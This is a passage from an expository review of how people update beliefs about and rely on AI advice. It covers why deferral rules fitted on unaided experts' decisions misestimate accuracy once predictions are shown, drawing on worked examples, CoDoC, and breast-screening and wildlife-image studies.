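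The main evidence comes from an experiment on people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy, rather than their beliefs about a case. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and questions about photographs. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on photographs. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or use the AI, learned whether the AI was right, and estimated how likely it was to be right next time.

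The benchmark for an ideal learner treats the starting belief, *p*<sub>0</sub>, as if it came from *S* earlier observations. After *c* correct answers and *f* failures, the belief should be

(*S* × *p*<sub>0</sub> + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

With *S* = 10 and a starting belief of 70%, one failure should reduce the belief to about 64%. Three successes and seven failures should reduce it to 50%. To estimate *S*, the researchers asked participants what they would believe if the next answer were right and if it were wrong. The two beliefs should differ by 1/(*S* + 1), so a gap of 10 percentage points implies that *S* is 9. On average, participants changed their beliefs about half as much as the benchmark required.

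Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of reported beliefs stayed exactly the same after feedback, so "half as far" doesn't necessarily mean that people are cautious learners. The slope relating actual to ideal changes was 0.49 overall but 0.95 among the reports that moved. They used separate regressions to model whether a report changed and how far it moved. The more the feedback differed from the current belief, the more likely the report was to change. Among the reports that changed, a 10-point larger difference went with about 2 points more movement.

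The 0.95 comes only from reports that moved, which excludes most of the evidence of under-reaction, so it doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly once they start paying attention. The researchers treat the figure as a description. Some people may also leave the slider alone because their belief has barely changed, for example from 70% to 68%. But people who never moved it had seen feedback as surprising as everyone else's, and they finished each task an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21.1 for the others. At least some of them probably failed to use the evidence.

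It is hard to say much about individuals from only ten rounds per task. "No change" was the best of the candidate models for 35.5% of the sequences the researchers classified. But when they simulated data from that model, their procedure identified it correctly only 60% of the time, and it identified the other models correctly less often.

### When the AI's reliability is unknown

Most people who receive advice have to guess how often it is wrong. In the experiment on three tasks, people carried their guesses from one task to the next. A guess 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting guess about 3 points higher in the next. Biswas and colleagues call this irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants used one assistant throughout, and its performance on grammar is some evidence of its general quality. The stronger criticism is that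 participants were slow to correct these guesses.

In a logistic regression on both guesses, believing the AI to be 10 points more accurate multiplied the odds of using it by about 1.2, and 10 points more confidence in oneself multiplied them by about 0.86. The two papers differ on whether participants saw the AI's answer before choosing. According to the original, the answer appeared only in the feedback, in which case participants were choosing whether to delegate, not whether to follow a displayed prediction.

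The experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* tested displayed advice on individual cases. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI's errors arise.) 377 Americans looked at photographs of 160 faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI's prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimates. The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, and they left 78.6% of their estimates unchanged.

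The researchers fitted a version of the Grether model and two alternatives. Under the contraction rule, people move a fixed share of the way towards a standard belief that the message suggests, whatever they thought before:

final = ε × own + (1 − ε) × standard belief

Under the other rule, inertial updating, people change their estimate only if it conflicts with the message. If people read "More likely Over 21" as meaning at least a 68% chance, those already above 68% keep their estimate, and those below it move part of the way up to 68%.

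These rules differ most when the AI contradicts someone who was nearly certain. On the log-odds scale, an estimate near 0% needs very strong evidence to move far. Under the other two rules, the estimates that disagree most with the advice move furthest. The table applies the fitted rules to three first estimates after the advice "More likely Over 21". The Bayesian row treats the advice as independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 2.75.

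| Rule | Own estimate 2.5% | Own estimate 45% | Own estimate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, ignoring overlap | 7% | 69% | 98% |
| Grether model, fitted | 10% | 62% | 95% |
| Contraction, fitted | 27% | 57% | 92% |
| Inertial updating, fitted | 29% | 54% | 95% |
| What participants did, approximately | 32% | 53% | almost no change |

Across all the data, the fitted Grether model captured 42% of the predictable variation, contraction 91% and inertial updating 95%. With its threshold fixed at 50%, inertial updating has only one parameter to estimate and did as well as contraction, which has four. Telling half the participants how often the AI was right in each situation made little difference to how they updated.

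Participants differed in which model predicted their behavior better, which the averages don't show. When the researchers fitted the models to each participant separately, the Grether model predicted better than the full version of inertial updating for 37.7% of them.

The large movements from near-certainty may also have a simpler explanation. The typical participant took four seconds to give a first estimate, so an estimate of 2% probably contains a good deal of error. Someone told that they are wrong may look at the face again and revise their first estimate as well as adding the AI's evidence to it. The models ranked in the same order when the researchers replaced reports of exactly 0% and 100% with less extreme values, but that doesn't rule out the possibility that participants looked again. Participants never learned whether the AI had been right, so the experiment tests how people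 respond to advice of unknown reliability, not how they learn its reliability.

### Attention and motive

Studying a case takes effort, and advice can change how much effort seems worthwhile. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, use a theory called rational inattention, in which people choose how much to find out and pay a mental cost for what they learn. The decision-maker maximises

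expected payoff − λ × information gathered

where λ is the cost of each unit of information. The AI provides some information free of this cost.

In the simplest case, with two equally likely answers and a payoff of 1 for being right, the solution is to study until the probability of being right reaches a fixed level that depends on λ. If that level is 90% and the AI's prediction makes one answer 80% likely, the person studies less but still reaches 90%. If the prediction makes it 95% likely, they accept it without studying and repeat any error the AI makes. Advice can also increase effort. A doctor who thinks a disease is only 5% likely won't look further, but will after seeing a prediction of 40%.

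In this model, information that takes no effort to acquire always improves overall accuracy, although it can make one kind of error more common. Limited attention of this kind therefore can't by itself explain why the radiologists didn't improve on average.

In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model people who respond to more than the information in a recommendation. A judge who releases a defendant marked "high risk" may face far more blame if things go wrong than a judge who saw no score. The recommendation acts as a default, and people face a penalty for departing from it.

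In the earlier pneumonia example, missing a case was 4 times as bad as ordering a needless follow-up, so the radiologist ordered one when the risk was above 20%. If missing a case that the software flagged is 8 times as bad as a needless follow-up, the threshold falls to 11%. If a needless follow-up is twice as bad as before when the software has cleared the patient, the threshold rises to 33%. A radiologist who puts the risk at 15% with or without the software will then order a follow-up if it flags the patient and not otherwise, so the software changes the decision without changing the radiologist's estimate of the risk.

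Models in which people weigh costs and benefits have had little direct testing against the alternatives. In Li and colleagues' comparison, an earlier model of this type predicted 73.9% of decisions made with immediate advice, fewer than the nudge model and the general-purpose methods did. That model describes how people value risky outcomes, so its result provides little evidence about blame or limited attention.

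### Data that could tell the models apart

Researchers could separate changes in belief from changes in motive by recording both beliefs and decisions. If advice affects decisions only by changing beliefs, a radiologist whose final estimate is 15% should make the same decision whatever the software recommended. If departing from advice has a downside for the radiologist, the decision will depend on the recommendation even when the final belief is the same. The radiology experiment recorded both beliefs and decisions, but its software displayed probabilities and made no explicit recommendation.

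How people respond to the order of an AI's mistakes could distinguish a learning model from a trust model. The ideal learner's formula uses only the number of successes and failures, so three errors at the start have the same final effect as three at the end. A model with hidden trust generally predicts that recent errors matter more. Testing this requires feedback after each case, which the radiologists and the people judging faces never received.

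Effort is harder to observe, but researchers can record how long people examine a case and vary the reward for accuracy. Rational inattention predicts that people will spend less time on a case when the advice is confident, and that higher stakes will partly reverse this. A model in which people give advice a fixed weight predicts neither effect. The $120 bonus made no detectable difference to the radiologists, but this is only weak evidence against rational inattention because they may already have been trying as hard as they could.

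Varying how often people receive advice would also help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) found that people responded more strongly when advice was scarcer, which a constant weight on advice wouldn't predict. They may have paid more attention to the advice because it was unusual, or they may have inferred that a system that rarely gives advice does so only when the advice is useful. Withholding advice at random, and telling participants so, would remove the second explanation.

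Most of these tests work best with a record of what each person thought before seeing the advice. Tejeda and colleagues' method can estimate those initial judgments without asking for them, but it relies on the assumption that people form an independent answer even when the AI's answer is already on the screen.

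## Why do deferral rules fitted on unaided experts fail once advice is shown?

Developers usually fit a deferral rule on decisions the expert made without seeing the model's prediction, so the rule relies on *u*. If the screen shows the prediction with a deferred case, the hospital gets *w* instead. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* points out that many theoretical models of deferral still treat people's answers as independent of how the AI's output is presented.

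### From *u* to *w*

Advice changes an expert's accuracy only through helpful and harmful switches, so, as before,

*w* = *u* + P(helpful switch) − P(harmful switch)

This holds whatever the expert's reasons for switching. To predict *w* before anyone has measured it, one also needs to know how often each kind of switch is possible and how often the expert makes it. With two possible labels, a helpful switch is possible only when the expert would be wrong and the model is right, and a harmful one only when the expert would be right and the model is wrong. If their errors are independent within a given kind of case, these situations have probabilities *q*(1 − *u*) and *u*(1 − *q*). Write α<sub>help</sub> and α<sub>harm</sub> for the share of possible switches of each kind that the expert actually makes. Then

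*w* = *u* + α<sub>help</sub> *q*(1 − *u*) − α<sub>harm</sub> *u*(1 − *q*)

Some clinical studies now report the two kinds of switch separately. For example, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports both a "correction" rate and a "misleading" rate among physicians who reconsidered a diagnosis after seeing an AI agent's suggestions.

If the expert switches equally often in both situations, the equation reduces to the one from the previous section, *w* = *u* + α(*q* − *u*). It holds even if the errors aren't independent, because the cases that both the expert and the model get right cancel out.

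### Advice on the model's weakest cases

The standard rule defers when *u* is at least as large as *q*, so *q* − *u* is zero or negative on every deferred case. If an expert follows good and bad advice equally often, seeing the prediction on such a case can lower their accuracy but not raise it. These are the cases where the model is weaker than the expert, and usually also where its advice is most often wrong.

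A model can be much less accurate on the cases it defers than on the cases it keeps. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a system that looks for animals in wildlife camera photographs and defers about 1% of them to people. The model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. Anyone who judged its advice by its overall accuracy would trust it far too much on the deferred images.

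Here is a worked example with two possible labels and independent errors within each type of case. Easy cases make up 70% of the total, and the model gets 95% of them right. On the other 30%, the hard cases, the model is right 60% of the time and the unaided expert 80%. The rule keeps the easy cases and defers the hard ones, so its developers expect an accuracy of

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.905

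Now the hospital shows the prediction on deferred cases, and half of all disagreements end with the expert switching. On hard cases the expert would be right and the model wrong 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.4), so harmful switches happen in 16% of them. The expert would be wrong and the model right 12% of the time (0.2 × 0.6), so helpful switches happen in 6%. Advised accuracy is therefore 0.80 + 0.06 − 0.16, or 0.70, and the system's accuracy is

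0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.875

So the system makes 12.5 mistakes per 100 cases instead of the 9.5 its developers promised.

Deferring the hard cases is still the right choice here, since 0.70 is better than the model's 0.60. The same generally holds for experts who switch indiscriminately, because their *w* lies between *u* and *q*. For these experts, the rule overstates the system's accuracy but still picks the right decision-maker.

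Mozannar and Sontag allow for a penalty on every deferral to account for the expert's time, which changes this result. Suppose the penalty is 0.15, meaning that the hospital would accept 15 extra mistakes to avoid 100 consultations. The unaided expert is then worth 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 on a hard case. That beats the model's 0.60, so a rule fitted on *u* defers. But the advised expert is worth only 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55, so the hospital would do better to let the model decide. In this example the rule makes the wrong choice at any penalty between 0.10 and 0.20.

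To avoid losing accuracy on the hard cases deferred to them, experts must be good at telling right advice from wrong. They break even only if they are 0.32/0.12, or about 2.7, times as likely to switch when the model is right as when it is wrong. The hypothetical experts in the earlier table of 1,000 decisions made 40% of the possible helpful switches and 30% of the harmful ones, so their accuracy on these hard cases would fall from 80% to about 75%.

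### Cases the rule never sends

The opposite mistake is to automate a case that the expert and the model would decide better together. Take a kind of case on which the model is right 85% of the time and the unaided expert 80%. A rule fitted on *u* gives these cases to the model. But suppose this expert makes 60% of the possible helpful switches and only 10% of the harmful ones. That isn't far-fetched for a task like finding a small tumour, where a correct hint can make it obvious and a wrong one may point at nothing in particular. Then

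*w* = 0.80 + 0.6 × (0.85 × 0.20) − 0.1 × (0.80 × 0.15) = 0.80 + 0.102 − 0.012 = 0.89

The advised expert beats the model by four points, so consulting them is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.04.

Automating too many cases is harder to notice than deferring too many. A hospital that defers too many cases to its experts will eventually see that they are less accurate than expected. But experts never see the automated cases, so nobody finds out how well they would have done on them with advice.

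*To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which the expert and the machine have different information and each is right half the time. Any rule that assigns each case to one of them is also right half the time, while a predictor that combines their information does better. That predictor is a program, and a person shown the machine's output might combine the two less well. But a rule that can only choose between the expert and the machine cannot use both.

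When there are several experts, advice can also change which of them should get the case. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, note that standard learning to defer treats the information available to each expert as fixed. They show that an expert who is worse without advice can become the best choice if the advice reduces their errors by enough to close the gap and justify obtaining it. For example, a specialist might be right 82% of the time with or without the prediction, while a generalist improves from 78% to 86% with it. A rule trained on unaided decisions would send the case to the specialist, even though the generalist would be more accurate with the prediction.

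### A weaker check on the model

Even a correct value of *w* doesn't measure whether the expert catches the model's mistakes, which hospitals care about. On the hard cases in the first example, the unaided expert is right 80% of the time when the model is wrong. After seeing the prediction, the expert abandons half of those correct answers and is right only 40% of the time. The share of hard cases that both get wrong rises from 8% to 24%.

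When experts see the model's advice, their agreement with it is weaker evidence that the answer is right. With advice, agreement on the hard cases rises from 56% to 78%, but the share of those agreed answers that are right falls from 86% to 69%. A hospital that treats agreement as a sign of safety might therefore think that safety had improved. It would also see fewer overrides, which often reveal that a model has started to fail. If it later trains a new model on these decisions, the new model will copy some of the old one's errors.

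This can happen even when advice improves accuracy. In the second example, the expert's accuracy rises from 80% to 89%, but the share of the model's errors that they catch falls from 80% to 72%. In every harmful switch, the expert accepts a model error that they would have caught alone.

Recorded decisions may also not capture how much effort experts make once advice is shown. Experts made those decisions knowing that nobody else would give an answer. With a prediction on the screen, they may study the case less, which makes their own judgment worse when they disagree with the prediction. If less careful reading lowers the accuracy of that judgment from 80% to 70% on the hard cases, and half of disagreements still end in a switch, the final accuracy is 0.70 + 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.70), or 65% instead of 70%. The extra loss comes from reduced effort rather than persuasion, so a test that asks experts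 for a careful first answer before showing the prediction would probably miss it.

Effort can also go up, since someone who learns that a case defeated the software might look harder.

### Hiding the prediction

The obvious reply is to hide the prediction whenever the system defers. The expert then decides under the same conditions as in the training data, and *u* is the right number again. In the first example this restores the promised accuracy of 0.905. It also keeps the expert's errors from following the model's. With the option to hide, a designer has three accuracies to compare (before any charge for the expert's time):

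| | Model alone, *q* | Expert alone, *u* | Advised expert, *w* | Rule fitted on *u* | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases, first example | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Defer | Expert, prediction hidden |
| Second example | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.89 | Automate | Expert, prediction shown |

Hiding the prediction solves the problem in the first row but not in the second, where a system that never shows predictions can't do better than 0.85. How much this matters depends on how common the second kind of case is. The best policy that Agarwal and colleagues calculated for chest X-rays hid the prediction in most of the cases that went to radiologists, which suggests that always hiding it would lose little for that tool.

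Some designers prefer to hide the AI's prediction to protect the expert's judgment. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, which describes a tool for grading liver scarring, warns that showing AI results directly can bias radiologists without their noticing. The tool's decision model instead determines which scans need a radiologist, and it reduced the number of scans needing one by 74% to 92%. Other designers give the expert advice with each deferred case. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a survey, describes a "guided deferral" system in which a language model hands uncertain cases to a person along with the main reasons for and against the diagnosis. Those reasons may help the person reason through the case, but designers can't tell from a record of unaided decisions how accurate the person will be after reading them.

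A difficulty with hiding is that the expert may still know that the system deferred, and that is information too.

### What people do when told that an AI deferred

Bondi and colleagues tested this directly, using photographs from Snapshot Serengeti, a project in which volunteers label images from motion-triggered cameras. The task is to say whether an image contains an animal. About seven in ten do not, because wind and heat often set off the cameras. The model gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and the system defers to a person when the score falls inside a chosen interval. The researchers chose that interval using the volunteers' existing labels, so the rule was fitted on unaided people.

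They then recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 images that the system had deferred. Every participant saw 20 images in each of four conditions: no message, a message that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, and both the message and the prediction.

| Message shown with the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 57% |
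| Both | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report.) Telling people about the deferral made them more accurate, but showing them the prediction made them less so, which is why the best message was the deferral alone. The researchers suspect that people who saw it expected a difficult image and concentrated harder, but they did not record how long anyone spent on each image.

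When people saw the prediction without the deferral message, their accuracy fell by 8.7 points, from 50.6% to 41.9%, on images the model had got wrong. On images it had got right, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points, from about 66%. Relative to the room for change, wrong and right predictions had about equal influence, although Bondi and colleagues describe the wrong ones as more influential. Wrong predictions eliminated roughly 17% of the right answers people would have given, and right predictions corrected roughly 15% of the wrong ones. These are net changes for the group, so they don't count individual switches, but they look like the indiscriminate switching in the first worked example. People had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, partly because they tended to struggle with the same images as the model.

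The size of the loss depends on how the researchers picked the images. They balanced the set so that the model was right on exactly half, but it was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred. At 57.7%, the same two effects would nearly cancel, and the loss from showing the prediction would shrink from about 1.8 points to about 0.7.

The gain from the deferral message may not fully carry over either. Participants did not know that every image had been deferred, and they saw the message on only half of them. It may have worked by marking some images as harder than others. In a real system where people see only deferred cases, the message would appear every time and might soon stop having any effect, or people might change what they expect to find. Two experts who work with the Serengeti images also took the test, and both did better with the deferral message. But Bondi and colleagues doubt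 that the exact pattern will hold for other datasets or levels of expertise.

In other settings too, people's accuracy on deferred cases seems likely to depend on the message shown with them. Even a system that hides its prediction has to choose a message, and the volunteers' old labels couldn't have shown which would work best. This system deferred only 1% of images, so a change of 3.5 points in accuracy on those images moves overall accuracy by less than 0.04 points. If a hospital deferred a third of its cases, the same change would move overall accuracy by about 1.2 points.

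### CoDoC

The best-known medical deferral system is CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), presented in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022). It is designed to work with any existing diagnostic AI, including commercial ones that the hospital can't inspect or change. For each past case, it needs only the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.

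From these, CoDoC estimates how accurate the AI and the clinician are at each score. It smooths the estimates because cancers are rare (one of the American datasets had only 26 for fitting the rule) and raw counts would be mostly noise. It then defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician's record is better, with a setting for how much missed disease counts relative to false alarms. This is the same comparison of *u* with *q*, made separately at each score.

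The clinicians' opinions came from archives. For British breast screening, Dvijotham and colleagues used mammograms taken between 2012 and 2015 at two English centres, with either the first reader's opinion or the final decision after a second reader and any arbitration. For tuberculosis, they used three radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka. The diagnostic AIs processed these images afterwards, so none of the readers had seen their output. However, the second reader of a British mammogram can see the first reader's opinion, so the double-reading figures already include the effect of a colleague's advice.

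On paper, CoDoC's results are impressive. When it deferred to the full double-reading process in the British data, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% with no loss of sensitivity, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. It also improved on three of five commercial tuberculosis systems. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that hardly any gain was available for the two strongest, since even a rule fitted to the test data and allowed to defer in up to ten separate ranges of the score barely beat the AI.

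This limit applies to handing cases to radiologists who decide as they did in the archive, but the paper treats it as a limit on any deferral strategy that uses the AI's score. The second worked example shows that an advised expert can still add something when the model is so strong that an unaided expert adds nothing. A hospital that used this test to decide whether its radiologists had anything to add could therefore reach the wrong answer.

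CoDoC sends deferred images to a standard clinical workflow without the diagnostic AI, so archived readings by unaided clinicians are a reasonable guide to their performance as long as the hospital keeps to that workflow. Dvijotham and colleagues say that their results assume the clinician and the AI read independently, that many clinicians instead use such tools as assistants, and that AI support can bias decisions without the clinician being aware of it. They simulated deployment with old data and call for prospective studies of how clinicians and the AI interact. Google DeepMind (2023) likewise described the medical setting as "hypothetical" in its announcement of the work.

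### Tests in breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) is the closest prospective test of this kind of system. It followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in Germany, where two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI tagged 57% of the scans as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert, called a "safety net", only if the radiologist had already judged the scan unsuspicious. Radiologists saw no prediction for the scans in between.

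So this system hides the AI's opinion when the AI is unsure, and when the AI is confident of cancer, the system waits for the radiologist's own reading before showing an alert. With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The delayed alert, called the safety net, appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists rejected it in just over half of cases, and the alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses and 337 recalls in which doctors found no cancer. The 204 diagnoses are helpful switches like the one in the second worked example, and an archive of unaided readings would have recorded them only as misses.

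The study is weaker evidence that hiding predictions on uncertain scans helps, because no group of radiologists was shown those predictions. The radiologists also chose for each scan whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the new viewer lacked features they needed for difficult images. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this, and several checks supported the corrected result. The switching also matters for designing rules about what experts see, because experts may have other software open.

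Even with the score hidden and no prediction shown, a radiologist who noticed that a scan had no normal tag had evidence that the woman was more than twice as likely as average to have cancer. Doctors found cancer in about 6 women per 1,000 overall, but in about 14 per 1,000 of those whose scans had no normal tag.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 30 seconds on untagged scans without an alert. Some of that gap must exist because normal scans are easier, and the researchers couldn't measure reading times in the control group. Among scans the AI considered normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group, where the tag wasn't shown. The lower rate in the AI group would fit with less careful reading. But the cancer counts are tiny, the groups weren't randomised, and the AI group recalled slightly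 more of these women, so the difference is weak evidence.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen under full deferral, with nobody reading the scans tagged as normal. The detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would be 15% lower. Like the CoDoC results, this estimate reuses decisions that radiologists made under a different arrangement, in which they also read the scans tagged as normal.

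A British study shows how much can change when people respond to an AI's opinion instead of having their past decisions combined with it. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second of two human readers with an AI, using past mammograms from 50,000 women. At one centre, a case went to arbitration when the two readers disagreed, and at the other, it did so whenever either reader wanted to recall the woman. Earlier retrospective studies simulated the arbitrators' decisions, but in this study 22 readers, working in pairs, made them.

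Before arbitration, the first human reader or the AI had flagged 65.4% of the cancers, compared with 55.7% for two human readers. (Both figures are low because the total includes cancers found up to 39 months later.) Arbitration lowered these figures to 49.2% and 48.0%, which removed almost all of the AI's advantage. But it also raised the share of healthy women correctly cleared in the AI group from 88.2% to 96.8%. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, 80 of whom were diagnosed only later, between screenings or at the next one.

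Distrust alone doesn't explain this, although the readers were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of those cases. For 84 of the women, Warren and colleagues could compare the AI's marks with the true location of the cancer. In 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators were right to reject what it showed them, even though the woman had cancer. In 24 others, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still overruled it.

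## How can advised accuracy be measured, and how long does the estimate hold?

Measuring *w* requires decisions made with the prediction on the screen, so an archive of unaided decisions isn't enough. A hospital that only wants to know how often its advised experts are right can show them the prediction exactly as the finished system will, then compare their decisions with the truth. Finding out what the advice changed is harder, because that requires comparing the same expert's decisions on the same case with and without the prediction. The first decision affects the second, because an expert who has seen the prediction can't put it out of mind, and one who has already judged the case will look at it differently the second time.

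### Four study designs

Researchers get around this in four main ways. Each lets in something besides the advice that could explain a difference.

| Design | What researchers compare | What else could cause a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat reading | The same expert on the same case, in separate sessions | Memory of the first session, or practice since then |
| Before and after | The same expert on the same case, minutes apart | A second look at the case, or reluctance to change a recorded answer |
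| Random display | The same expert on different cases | Chance differences between cases, or habits picked up from the advised ones |
| Separate groups | Different experts on the same cases | Differences in skill between the groups |

Repeat reading and before-and-after designs show individual switches. Random display and separate groups give only the net change.

When experts read the same cases first alone and then with AI assistance, part of any gain could come from having seen the cases before. Every radiologist in *The virtual reference radiologist* read the cases in that order, with a gap between sessions that averaged 6.3 days and ranged from 0 to 18. Agarwal and colleagues reduced this problem by varying the order and leaving longer gaps.

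Before-and-after designs have the same problem over a shorter period. A control group that looked again without seeing anything new would separate the effect of the advice from the effect of a second look.

Random display gives the most trustworthy average, since only chance determines which cases come with a prediction. But it assumes that seeing predictions on some cases doesn't change how the expert decides the others, and evidence from colonoscopy puts that in doubt.

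### How many cases a study needs

Suppose experts are right 80% of the time alone and 83% with advice. A study that compares separate sets of decisions needs this many in each condition:

*n* = 7.85 × [*u*(1 − *u*) + *w*(1 − *w*)] / (*w* − *u*)²

The factor of 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Here *n* is about 2,630, so the study needs more than 5,000 decisions in all.

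If the same expert judges every case both ways, only the changed decisions matter, and the number of cases is

*n* = 7.85 × [helpful + harmful − (helpful − harmful)²] / (helpful − harmful)²

where "helpful" and "harmful" are the rates of each kind of switch over all cases. In the earlier table of 1,000 decisions these rates were 6% and 3%, which gives about 780 cases, each judged twice. Experts also change some answers on a second reading for no particular reason. If rereading alone turned 5% of answers from wrong to right and another 5% from right to wrong, the study would need about 1,650 cases.

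*The virtual reference radiologist* included 240 cases, more than the researchers' plan had called for. Accuracy rose 2.9 points, from 75.4% to 78.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant. If switches were as common as in the table of 1,000 decisions, a study of 240 cases would reliably detect only a change of about five points or more.

These figures are for a single kind of case. If 30% of cases are hard, a study needs 2,600 cases to collect 780 hard ones. The formulas also assume that every decision is independent, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. This similarity matters most when a study compares separate groups. If each expert reads 60 cases, and the correlation between any two of an expert's results is 0.02, the required number of decisions rises by a factor of 1 + 59 × 0.02, or 2.18. The study then needs about 96 experts in each group.

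### A first judgment changes the final one

A before-and-after study has to ask for a first judgment, and asking can change how often experts agree with the AI. In the experiment with veterinary radiologists, Fogliato and colleagues found that final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the one-step workflow and 89% in the two-step workflow, which asked for a first judgment. Those percentages greatly understate the difference, because nearly all of the 33 findings are absent in any one dog and nobody disputes their absence. When the AI flagged a finding as present, radiologists reported it 71% of the time in the one-step workflow and 65% in the two-step workflow.

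The flag appeared only when the AI's confidence reached 60%, so Fogliato and colleagues could compare findings just below that threshold with findings just above it. One-step radiologists reported 20% of the findings to which the AI gave a confidence of 55% to 59%, and 48% of those between 60% and 65%. For two-step radiologists, the figures were 25% and 40%. The two-step group rarely changed their minds after seeing the AI's output, so their 15-point increase probably occurred because the findings above the threshold were easier to see. The one-step group's increase was 28 points, and the 13-point difference between the groups is a better measure of the flag's influence than the full 28 points.

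Two-step radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional findings, so advice changed their accuracy by at most 0.7 points. That limit doesn't apply to people who see the AI's output from the start. On the findings where radiologists disagree least, the one-step group was more accurate than the two-step group when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). A hospital that measured *w* before and after advice, but then showed predictions from the start, might underestimate both how much correct predictions help and how much wrong ones hurt.

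The groups had only 11 and 8 members, so differences in skill could account for some of these gaps. The order also doesn't always affect accuracy. In an earlier online experiment by Fogliato and others, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and those who gave an initial answer before seeing the AI's recommendation were about as accurate as those who saw it with the question.

### Too little reliance, or reliance on the wrong cases

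Once researchers have recorded people's first judgments, they can measure how well those people use advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a common method, which counts how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they stay when they were right and the AI was wrong. For the experts in the table of 1,000 decisions, these rates are 40% and 70%. The rates don't measure how much better anyone could have done with the information available.

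*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker that sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, and must choose one of the two answers. It defines the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI. It then calculates how well the ideal decision-maker would do if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did, but could choose in which disagreements to do so.

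Suppose 150 of the 250 disagreements in the table involve clear images and the other 100 involve blurred ones. The AI is right on 120 of the clear images, and the expert is right on 70 of the blurred ones.

| Decision-maker | Disagreements in which they follow the AI | Right answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 250 | 850 |
| Ideal: AI on clear images, expert on blurred ones | 150 | 890 |
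| Ideal, but limited to 90 switches | 90 | 854 |
| The actual experts | 90 | 830 |

The experts get 60 fewer cases right than the ideal. They lose 36 of these by following the AI too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 24 by following it on the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. The paper divides both losses by the gap between the ideal score and the score of the experts or the AI alone, whichever is higher. Here that gap is 40 cases. Persuading these experts to trust the AI more could recover the 36 cases, but they would need to learn that it does badly on blurred images to recover the other 24.

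Guo and colleagues applied this to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and others had people answer questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and others suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this lowered their performance very little, and most of their loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from their judgments, so the experiment could hardly have shown complementarity, whatever the participants did.

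The method needs a judgment made before the advice, so it has the same weakness as any before-and-after study. The ideal score is also hard to estimate when every case is unique. If an analyst treats each image as its own category, the ideal decision-maker gets credit for every case that either the person or the AI got right. In the example, that is 950 cases, which nobody could achieve in practice. Guo and colleagues calculated the ideal score this way for their main results, then checked that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases.

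### From one expert to another

Even a good estimate of *w* is an average over the experts in the study. When Yu and colleagues divided 136 radiologists by how much each actually benefited from the AI, the top half had reduced their error by 0.47 points on a 100-point scale, while the bottom half had increased theirs by 0.36. When the radiologists were divided by the benefit predicted from their backgrounds, the top half improved by 0.07 points and the bottom half by 0.09. A hospital therefore can't expect to use radiologists' backgrounds to identify who will benefit.

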